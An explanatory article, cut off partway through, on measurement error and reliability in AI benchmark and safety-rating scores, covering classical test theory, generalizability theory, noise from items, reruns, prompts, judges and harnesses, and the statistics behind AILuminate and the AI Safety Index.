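# Measurement error and reliability in composite AI benchmark and safety-rating scores

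## What is a composite AI score, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

A composite AI score is a single number that combines several benchmark results, indicators or ratings for an AI model or an AI company. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, together with a rule for marking the answers. With a composite score, a buyer can rank ten models at a glance, and a researcher can plot progress as one line or use the score as one variable in a regression. But each score would have been somewhat different if the evaluator had picked other items, worded the prompts another way or run the model again the next day. Measurement error is the gap between the observed score and the average score over all those possible choices. Psychologists ran into the same problem with exams and intelligence tests more than a century ago, and much of psychometrics, the statistics of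 testing that they developed, also applies to AI models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a composite score that estimates a model's general capability from its results on at least four benchmarks. On its arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. It launched with over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Language models serving as judges mark each response from the tested model as violating the safety standard or not. The benchmark then converts the percentage of violations into one of five grades, mostly by comparing it with the percentage for a reference system (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

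The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts read evidence on the companies under 37 indicators and gave letter grades in each domain. The institute averages the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest part of psychometrics, begins with one equation for the score of one model:

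$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the observed score. $T$ is the true score, the average that the model would get over all the items, prompts, runs and raters that the evaluator could equally well have used. $E$ is the measurement error, the difference between $X$ and $T$ on this occasion. Despite its name, the true score is only a long-run average, so it keeps any flaw that every possible item shares.

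Nobody ever observes $T$, so the equation looks useless at first. It becomes useful once an evaluator has scored a whole group of models. Because $T$ is the average over repetitions, the errors around it average to zero, whether a model's true score is high or low. True scores and errors are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances across the group simply add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)$$

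The meaning of a claim depends heavily on what the phrase "could equally well have used" covers. The equation does not define this, so the person making the claim has to. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that the US standards institute published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions.

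Suppose a model takes a 200-question test, gives the same answers on every run, and gets 160 right. Its 80% score has no error as a measure of performance on those 200 questions. If the questions are a random draw from all questions of that kind, the score is also an estimate of performance on the full set, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or 2.8 percentage points. This error arises because another draw of 200 could include more or fewer questions that the model can answer.

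NIST evaluated 22 language models on tests including GPQA-Diamond, a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The uncertainty intervals were wider for generalized accuracy (accuracy on questions of this kind) than for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on these exact questions), so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy.

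Most people who cite a benchmark are making a claim that goes beyond its questions, whether they notice or not. "Model A is better at science than model B" is a claim about science in general, not just the 200 questions on a test. Similarly, the average grade from seven named experts in July 2026 summarizes their own opinions, but a reader who takes it as the opinion of AI safety experts at large has to count the choice of experts as a source of error. That choice does vary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had a panel of eight, and six of them sat again the following July.

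### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the models:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Reliability, $\rho$, runs from 0, when the scores are pure noise, to 1, when they contain no noise. If the evaluator tested the same models a second time with fresh items, fresh runs and so on, the errors on the two occasions would be unrelated. The two sets of scores would then share only $T$, and the correlation between them would be exactly $\rho$.

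Suppose twenty models have observed scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, on a test with a standard error of 4 points. The observed variance is 100 and the error variance is 16, so reliability is $1 - 16/100 = 0.84$. The remaining variance of 84 comes from the true scores, so their standard deviation is about 9.2. The observed scores are slightly more spread out than the true scores because noise has pushed some up and others down.

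An evaluator who starts from a published reliability can run the arithmetic backwards to the standard error of measurement:

$$\mathrm{SEM} = \mathrm{SD}(X)\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With the numbers above, this again gives a standard error of $10 \times \sqrt{0.16} = 4$ points. For a model that scored 70, an approximate 95% interval runs from 62 to 78. The interval is wide even though the test's reliability is 0.84, because reliability describes how well a test sorts a group, and a group that spans 40 points is easy to sort roughly. For a decision about one model, the standard error is more useful than the reliability.

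### Longer tests

The standard way to raise reliability is to add items. Suppose the evaluator makes the test $k$ times as long with more items of the same kind, and reports the average over items. The true scores stay where they were. The errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to $\mathrm{Var}(E)/k$. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

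$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Doubling the number of items in the twenty-model test raises its reliability from 0.84 to $2 \times 0.84 / 1.84 = 0.91$. The variances give the same result, since a true variance of 84 and an error variance of 8 make the reliability $84/92$. The standard error drops from 4 points to 2.8. Doubling the test again raises the reliability to 0.95 and lowers the standard error to 2 points. Each further gain requires adding twice as many items as the one before.

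The Spearman–Brown formula also explains how a benchmark can rank models when a single answer is mostly noise. In a simulation in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, one graded answer has a reliability of about 0.09. By the formula, a hundred such answers together have a reliability of 0.91.

All of this assumes that each added item brings its own independent error, which is often untrue in AI evaluations. Suppose that 6 of the 16 points of error variance come from a prompt template that the evaluator uses for every item and that suits some models better than others. Doubling the number of items halves only the other 10 points, so the error variance falls to 11 and reliability rises to 0.88 instead of the 0.91 calculated from the formula. Adding more items can't raise reliability above $84/90$, or 0.93, unless the evaluator also varies the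 template.

### Estimating reliability from one run

In the worked example, we knew the standard error. In practice, the evaluator often has only one table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each item, and must estimate reliability from it.

In the split-half method, the evaluator divides the items into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. This correlation, $r$, is the reliability of a test of half the length, so the evaluator estimates the full test's reliability using the Spearman–Brown formula with $k = 2$, which gives $2r/(1+r)$. The method's weakness is that different splits give different estimates.

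Cronbach's alpha gets rid of the arbitrary split and is, in effect, an average over all of them. For $M$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(X_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ is the variance of the scores on item $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is the variance of the total. If the items have nothing in common, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If models that do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the total spreads out more than that sum, and alpha rises towards 1. When some items separate strong models from weak ones far better than others do, which Stanford AIMS Lab regards as the normal state of AI benchmarks, alpha comes out lower than the real reliability.

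*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models monitor their own performance, reports results from both methods for 20 models. When its six tracks were split into two sets of three, the two halves correlated at 0.51, which the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts to 0.68. Alpha over the six tracks was only 0.54, so that particular split gave a favorable estimate. The paper defends the low alpha by arguing that self-monitoring is partly a different skill in each domain, so the tracks should not agree closely.

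That defence is fair if the total is used to make a claim about these six tracks. A model's special strength on one track is then part of its true score, and alpha underestimates the total's reliability. But if the claim is about self-monitoring in general, those strengths reflect which tracks the benchmark happens to contain. The reliability a user should expect is then close to 0.54, and the models would rank in a noticeably different order on another six tracks of the same kind.

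### The same test among nearly equal models

A benchmark's reliability depends on which models take it, because the formula includes $\mathrm{Var}(T)$, the variance of those models' true scores. People often talk about "the reliability of the benchmark", but it isn't a fixed property like the number of questions.

If an evaluator gives the same test, with its standard error of 4 points, only to models near the top of the market, the standard deviation of true scores might be 3 instead of 9.2. The error variance is still 16, but the true variance is now 9, so reliability falls from 0.84 to $9/25 = 0.36$ even though the test hasn't changed. To get back to 0.84 among these models, the evaluator would need a test more than nine times as long.

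*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability coefficient can vary widely even when the judge's error rate stays the same. An AI judge marked short science answers against ten-element checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated a judge with that same error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The KR-20 coefficient, which is Cronbach's alpha for items with two outcomes, rose from 0.01 when all answers had the same underlying quality to 0.68 when they differed most. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so a perfect judge would have received almost the same mediocre coefficient.

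Zhu used one judge and a purpose-built set of answers, so the exact values may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism will recur because it follows from the definition of reliability. A reliability coefficient cannot be interpreted without knowing the spread of the scores it came from, and one based on twenty models is imprecise even when the spread is known. If the twenty models are a random sample from a normal population, an observed standard deviation of 10 is compatible with a population value between about 7.6 and 14.6, and the reliability of 0.84 with one between 0.72 and 0.93.

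The amount of noise may also vary with a model's score. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that once the best models get almost every item right, the items provide hardly any information about how those models differ. A benchmark can then have high reliability across all models, old and new, and still be useless for ranking the newest.

### Bias and validity

Random error changes from one repetition to the next and averages out, but systematic bias remains. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable because it gives the same reading every time, and repeating the measurement will not reveal the error. A bias that is the same for every model adds no variance, so it does not affect reliability. A bias that favours some models over others is worse, because it adds to $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ and makes the scores look more reliable than they would be without it.

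AILuminate's measured percentage of violations is probably too high, because Ghosh and colleagues designed its AI judges to let as few unsafe answers through as possible, which produces a high rate of false alarms. They argue that the reference system has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on the grades. This does help, but dividing a system's violation rate by the reference's does not cancel an error added to both. Suppose the judges raise a false alarm on 1% of safe answers and miss no unsafe ones. A system that truly violates the standard in 0.5% of its answers, against 1% for the reference, will have a measured rate of about 1.5%, against 2%. Its ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and its grade drops from Very Good to Good.

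Validity, which is separate from reliability, is whether a score measures what its publisher claims. Suppose the questions of a mathematics benchmark leaked onto the web, and some models were trained on data containing the answers. Those models will score higher than the others on every run and on either half of the test, so alpha might be 0.95 even though the benchmark is measuring which models were trained on the answers. Low reliability limits validity, since a score that is mostly noise cannot measure anything well, but high reliability is not evidence that a score measures what its name suggests.

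*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested a questionnaire designed for language models. Its scales, with names such as Boldness and Deference, reached alphas between 0.930 and 0.974, and the models' scores hardly changed between independent runs. The paper cautions that this stability holds for repeated samples from the same 25 models and does not show that the scales would carry over to new ones. The models' descriptions of themselves also did not match their behaviour.

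## Where does the noise in a benchmark score come from, and how large is it?

The noise in a benchmark score has five main sources: the particular items on the test, the randomness in a model's answers from run to run, the wording of the prompt, the judge that grades the answers, and the software that runs the evaluation. Each is a facet, a feature of the measurement that the evaluator could have set differently. Measuring the facets separately is useful because they need different remedies. For example, adding items to the test does not correct for a judge that is too strict.

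### Items and repeated runs

An evaluator who runs every item several times can tell noise from the choice of items apart from noise between runs. Let $A$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of $A$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

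On each item, the model has some chance of answering correctly. Data variance is the spread of those chances across items, and it causes error when a test happens to contain unusually easy or hard items. Prediction variance arises because the model may get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. Dividing either variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives its contribution to the standard error.

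The two parts of the variance always add up to $p(1-p)$ for a model with accuracy $p$. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 3.9 points, regardless of how the variance is divided. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the prediction part. Wang found that the Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution fits the models' chances of success across items well, and under that distribution each part is exactly half of the total. This model's standard error on HumanEval would then approach 2.8 points as the number of runs increased, but would not fall below it.

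Reruns help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Models that take the same test get the same hard items, so much of the data noise cancels in the difference between their scores, but the run-to-run noise, or prediction noise, does not. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise in the difference was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, averaging over runs cut the standard error of a difference from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

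The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable next token (a word or piece of a word). On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise for agents, which work through a task in many steps. They tested three open-weight models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions) and two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination. The gap between the highest and lowest scores in each set of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

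Their results also give a rough check on Wang's curve. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks with one scaffold, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The curve predicts the same value, $\sqrt{0.344 \times 0.656 / (2 \times 500)} \approx 0.015$. Devstral-2 solved 63.5%, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with a predicted 1.5. Chance could explain that gap, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter.

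### Noise at temperature zero

In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, identical runs gave different answers even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so should give identical answers. The standard deviations at temperature zero ran from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and no agent's was smaller than at its usual temperature.

One cause of noise is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast inference software picks the order to suit the batch, the group of requests that the hardware processes together. A request may therefore get slightly different token probabilities depending on what else is in the batch. This usually has no effect, but if the two most probable tokens are almost tied, the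 model may choose the other one and continue from there with different text. For an agent, one changed token can lead to a different command, result and plan.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that they varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all near 0 or 1. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning has more chances to reach a near-tie between tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. A small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 points with 16-bit arithmetic and almost zero with 32-bit arithmetic. Nine points is about the most that independent errors could produce on a test with only 30 problems, since the percentage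 of heads in 30 coin flips has the same standard deviation.

### Prompt wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the right answers. The changes were typos, split words, quotation marks or blank lines around prompts, inserted personas, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The most damaging word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average by only 0.4 points. The largest average loss was 21.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with stray characters around its prompts.

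These figures overstate the noise in an ordinary evaluation, since each is the worst result in its category and few evaluators use prompts full of typos. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four ordinary wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Rankings can still change, because a new wording does not change every model's score by the same amount. Making just one of Romanou and colleagues' changes altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

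### Judges

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or responding to a dangerous request, have no answer key, so evaluators often use AI judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used 350,000 judgments to measure how much the choice of judge matters. In the main design, nine judges each scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), rating every answer three times from 0 to 5.

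With 30 items, one judge and one run, Anand's results imply a standard error of 0.21 to 0.45 points in a system's standing relative to the others, depending on the benchmark. With unlimited items, it would still be 0.14 to 0.39 points. The panel included one deliberately weak judge, which raises both ranges. The figures exclude any bias that all the judges share.

### Evaluation software

Evaluation software, often called a harness, presents the items to the model and scores its output. For a multiple-choice question, it can let the model write an answer and then look for the chosen letter, or it can check which option's text the model assigns the highest probability. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 questions under 26 combinations of scoring method, prompt format and option order. The scores of one model, gemma4-31b, ranged from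 31% to 89%. Of these three factors, the scoring method mattered most. Four models came first under at least one combination.

Parupudi's view that all 26 combinations are equally defensible is hard to accept for the most extreme ones. The questions have four options, so a score of 31% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model can score 89% on the same questions, the harness that produced the 31% is probably failing to measure the model's ability. An evaluator who noticed this would repair the harness rather than average the two results. But a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard often cannot tell which scoring method produced it.

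For agents, the harness, or scaffold, also supplies the tools and controls the loop in which the model acts. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained with R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% with nano-agent and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead was therefore 32 percentage points with nano-agent and half a point with R2E-Gym.

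Messing found a smaller effect in 22,198 trials of 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Some models did better with particular harnesses, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When task and harness variance are included, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

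### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational testing, puts all these sources into one model. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate one AI model's true score when items, prompts and judges can all vary. In a crossed design, the evaluated model answers every item under every prompt, and every judge grades every answer. The score on item $i$ with prompt $p$ from judge $j$ is then

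$$Y_{ipj} = \mu + a_i + b_p + c_j + (ab)_{ip} + (ac)_{ij} + (bc)_{pj} + e_{ipj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true score, $a_i$ is how much easier item $i$ is than the average item, $b_p$ is how much prompt $p$ raises scores across all items, and $c_j$ is the leniency of judge $j$. The terms in brackets are interactions, so $(ac)_{ij}$ is positive if judge $j$ is especially lenient about item $i$. Everything else, including run-to-run noise, goes into $e_{ipj}$. Every term except $\mu$ averages to zero, and the variance of each is called a variance component, written $\sigma^2_I$ for items, $\sigma^2_P$ for prompts, $\sigma^2_J$ for judges, $\sigma^2_{IJ}$ for item-by-judge disagreement, and so on. The theory assumes that the terms are independent, so the components add up to the total variance.

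The next step, called a G-study, is to estimate the components from a pilot. Take the simplest case, with one prompt, $n_I$ items and $n_J$ judges. The analyst computes two mean squares. $MS_J$ is $n_I$ times the variance of the judges' average scores. $MS_{IJ}$ measures how far individual scores stray from what the item's average and the judge's average would lead one to expect. Their expected values are

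$$\mathrm{E}[MS_J] = \sigma^2_{IJ,e} + n_I\,\sigma^2_J, \qquad \mathrm{E}[MS_{IJ}] = \sigma^2_{IJ,e}$$

where $\sigma^2_{IJ,e}$ is item-by-judge disagreement and leftover noise combined. Subtracting and dividing gives the estimate $\hat\sigma^2_J = (MS_J - MS_{IJ})/n_I$. The item component comes out in the same way, with items and judges trading places.

Suppose three judges pass 80%, 85% and 90% of the same 200 answers. The variance of these pass rates is 0.0025, so $MS_J$ is 0.5. If $MS_{IJ}$ is 0.05, the judge component is $(0.5 - 0.05)/200 = 0.00225$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. We subtract $MS_{IJ}$ because even judges with identical standards would differ a little on a finite set of answers.

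If each judge grades each item only once, researchers can't distinguish a judge's particular view of an item from random error. Separating the two requires repeated trials, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. Repeated trials can fail unnoticed, as in Anand's study, where 99.8% of the repeat requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply and made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Projecting the error of a new design

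Once the analyst has the components, a D-study (D for "decision") projects the standard error for any other number of items, prompts, judges and repeat runs $n_R$:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma^2_P}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_J}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IP}}{n_I n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IJ}}{n_I n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PJ}}{n_P n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_I n_P n_J n_R}$$

The formula divides each variance component by the number of independent draws the design takes from it. The example benchmark has an item variance of 0.2, a prompt variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points) and a judge variance of 0.0025 (5 points). It omits interactions and leftover noise to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives each component's contribution to the squared standard error in squared percentage points, so the square root of the sum is the standard error in percentage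 points.

| Design | Items | Prompt | Judge | Sum | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 10 | 4 | 25 | 39 | 6.2 points |
| 2,000 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 1 | 4 | 25 | 30 | 5.5 points |
| 200 items, 1 prompt, 3 judges | 10 | 4 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 4.7 points |

Adding two judges reduces the error by 1.5 points and requires 600 gradings in total, whereas using ten times as many items reduces it by less than a point and requires 2,000.

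Extra items help so little because the same prompt and the same judge affect every answer. If the judge is 5 points too lenient, the average over 200 answers is 5 points too high, and so is the average over 2,000. With one prompt and one judge, even unlimited items would leave a standard error of $\sqrt{29}$, or 5.4 points.

The usual standard error does not include this, because it is calculated from the spread of scores across items, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the spread unchanged. In the example, the usual formula gives 3.2 points for 200 items and 1.0 point for 2,000, so an evaluator who collects more data gets a narrower interval around a value that is just as far off.

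Messing showed the effect on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. AI judges rescored the matches, and the target was the average over three judges and five prompts. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the target reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

### Judges dominate on a safety benchmark

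Messing calls this approach total evaluation error and applies it to AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) each responded to 36 prompts, which left 141 responses after Messing dropped three refusals. Each response counts as one item. Three judges graded each item under five wordings of the grading prompt, with eight repetitions.

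The judges found 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mostly about the rest. Differences in how lenient the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Judges also reacted differently to the wording of the grading prompt, which added 12.4%. Together, these three judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and the wording of the prompt by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

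On this benchmark and in a second application to political text, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected ones are two to three times as large. The D-study suggests that AILuminate could affordably use three judges and three prompts instead of one of each, which would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with eight repetitions and five prompts, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

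It is less certain how far the judge figures generalize. Messing treats the judges as fixed, meaning deliberately chosen rather than randomly sampled from a population of judges. If a reader cares only about the average verdict of those three judges, their leniency is part of the score's definition, and Messing's intervals are too wide. In simulations, those intervals contained the fixed panel's value 99 to 100% of the time.

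Three judges are a very small sample for estimating what another judge would have decided. Even if they were drawn at random from a normal population, the standard deviation of leniency in that population could be anywhere from half the observed value to six times it. Messing repeated the analysis leaving out one judge at a time, and the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83%. No single judge therefore accounts for the result, but this check doesn't show how a fourth judge would grade.

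The percentages also don't apply to AILuminate's official grades. Version 1.0 used an ensemble of evaluators, and versions since 1.2 have used a single evaluator trained by MLCommons, which funded Messing's salary for this research.

### Items dominate on a multiple-choice test

MMLU is scored with an answer key and needs no judge, and Messing's breakdown of its variance looks entirely different. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. It therefore makes sense to spend a budget on adding items first, and to vary the prompt only after the items run out.

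However, the 2.7% depends on Messing's decision to exclude a fifth prompt because, unlike the others, it did not tell the model to answer with a letter. The harness cut off many of the answers to this prompt, and scoring those as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. Excluding the prompt seems right, but it makes the measured size of prompt noise depend on which prompts the analyst thinks an evaluator could equally well have used. Parupudi's range of 31% to 89% depends on the same kind of decision.

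### Variance of one answer and variance of the average

Messing's percentages are shares of the variance of the average score, and they hold only for a particular number of items, prompts and judges. The shares for a single answer can be very different on the same benchmark. In the worked example, items account for 98.6% of the variance of a single answer and the judge for 1.2%. When scores are averaged over 200 items, the items' share falls to 26% and the judge's rises to 64%.

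This explains much of an apparent contradiction between Messing's results and those of Romanou and colleagues. For each model, Romanou and colleagues divided the variance of single answers into stable differences between items and flips, where the same item switches between right and wrong when the prompt changes. Flips made up about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than 25% for commercial ones. On MMLU they made up over half, whereas Messing attributes 2.7% to prompts.

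Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure also includes run-to-run noise, and they therefore call it an upper bound. Messing averages over four prompts and many repetitions, which reduces the contribution of flips relative to that of items. The prompts also differ, and stray quotation marks and typos disrupt a model more than a reworded instruction does.

Even when noise accounts for half the variance of an answer, most of it adds no error to a benchmark score beyond the usual standard error. Flips that differ from item to item largely cancel in the average, and the standard error already includes what remains. It leaves out only shifts that move many items in the same direction.

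In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On the science questions of GPQA, gpt-5.5's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, while its chance of success on a typical question moved up or down by 4.9 points. The questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another. Gains and losses on individual questions do not always cancel out, though. On the same questions, gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 points on average, and adding more questions would not have removed that gain.

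Wang's comparison of data and prediction noise, like Romanou and colleagues' figures, starts from the variance of single answers. But Wang measures noise from the choice of items and from repeated runs, both of which shrink as a test gets longer. Such a study can show whether to add more items or more runs, but it can't detect error from a prompt or judge that stays the same throughout.

### Judges and rankings

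Messing's AILuminate analysis pools the responses of four models and estimates how uncertain their overall safety rate is, so a judge's general leniency counts as error. That leniency does not affect a ranking, but a judge who favours particular systems distorts one, and Messing's model has no term for such favouritism.

Anand's does. With systems as the things to be compared, the reliability of scores from a single judge approaches a ceiling as the number of items grows:

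$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{SJ}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_S$ is the variance of the systems' true scores and $\sigma^2_{SJ}$ is the variance from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges and 0.798 with only the six current-generation judges. With 30 items, an evaluator would need 25 judges from the wider group, or 5 from the current-generation group, to reach a reliability of 0.8. The ceiling is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states which judges were eligible.

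The grading method can matter more than the number of judges. When Anand had judges pick the better of two answers, shown in both orders, instead of scoring each answer, the ceiling rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough.

### Noise as an opportunity for gaming

A developer can profit from noise by submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Earlier research that Messing cites documented 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. Even if all the variants are equally good, the expected gain is

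$$\mathrm{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)] \times \sigma_{\text{pipeline}}$$

where $K$ is the number of variants, the $Z$s are independent standard normal draws, and $\sigma_{\text{pipeline}}$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The best of 27 such draws lies about two standard deviations above average.

Using the 4,676 Arena matches, Messing estimated a gain of 56 Elo rating points if one AI judge with one prompt replaced the human voters. Averaging over three judges and five prompts lowered the gain to 32 points, a 43% reduction. With human voting on the same matches, the gain was 45 points.

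These estimates come from a small sample, with a median of 163 matches per model. The median model on the live leaderboard has 3,464 votes at launch, and with that many votes Messing projects a gain of 10 points with human voters, 7 with the averaged judges and 41 with the single judge. More matches reduce random error, but a developer can still pick the variant that suits the single judge and single prompt.

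## How reliable are safety scores given by experts and AI judges?

Scores for a company's governance or its plans to control future AI systems depend partly on who gives them, because someone has to read the evidence and judge it without an answer key. The same is true of many safety benchmark items. For example, people can disagree about whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a number

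For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects public material on each company, such as system cards, research papers, policies, news reports and results on outside safety benchmarks. It also sends each company a survey of about 35 questions. Staff sort the evidence into grading sheets, and reviewers give letter grades in the domains within their expertise. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

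The institute's scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and a plus or minus changes a grade by 0.3. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. In December 2025, Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67. The domains count equally even though Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so a typical Existential Safety indicator carries two and a half times the weight of a typical Information Sharing indicator.

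| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | |

The top three companies hardly moved between the editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score slipped from just above 2.3, the value of a C+, to just below it. The text of the July edition still lists 2.28 as a C+.

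The assessment and the companies' disclosures changed, as well as the companies' behaviour. In July the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to Current Harms, and two reviewers left the panel while one joined. Meta answered the survey in July but not in December, and xAI did the reverse. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so some of Meta's rise and xAI's fall may reflect what they disclosed. But DeepSeek answered neither survey and still fell furthest, so survey participation can't explain all of the changes in scores.

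### What the averages show without the individual grades

The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential and gives no measure of spread or agreement alongside the averages in either edition. Readers therefore can't calculate how reliable the scores are, but they can work out a few things from the December edition, which gives domain scores to two decimal places.

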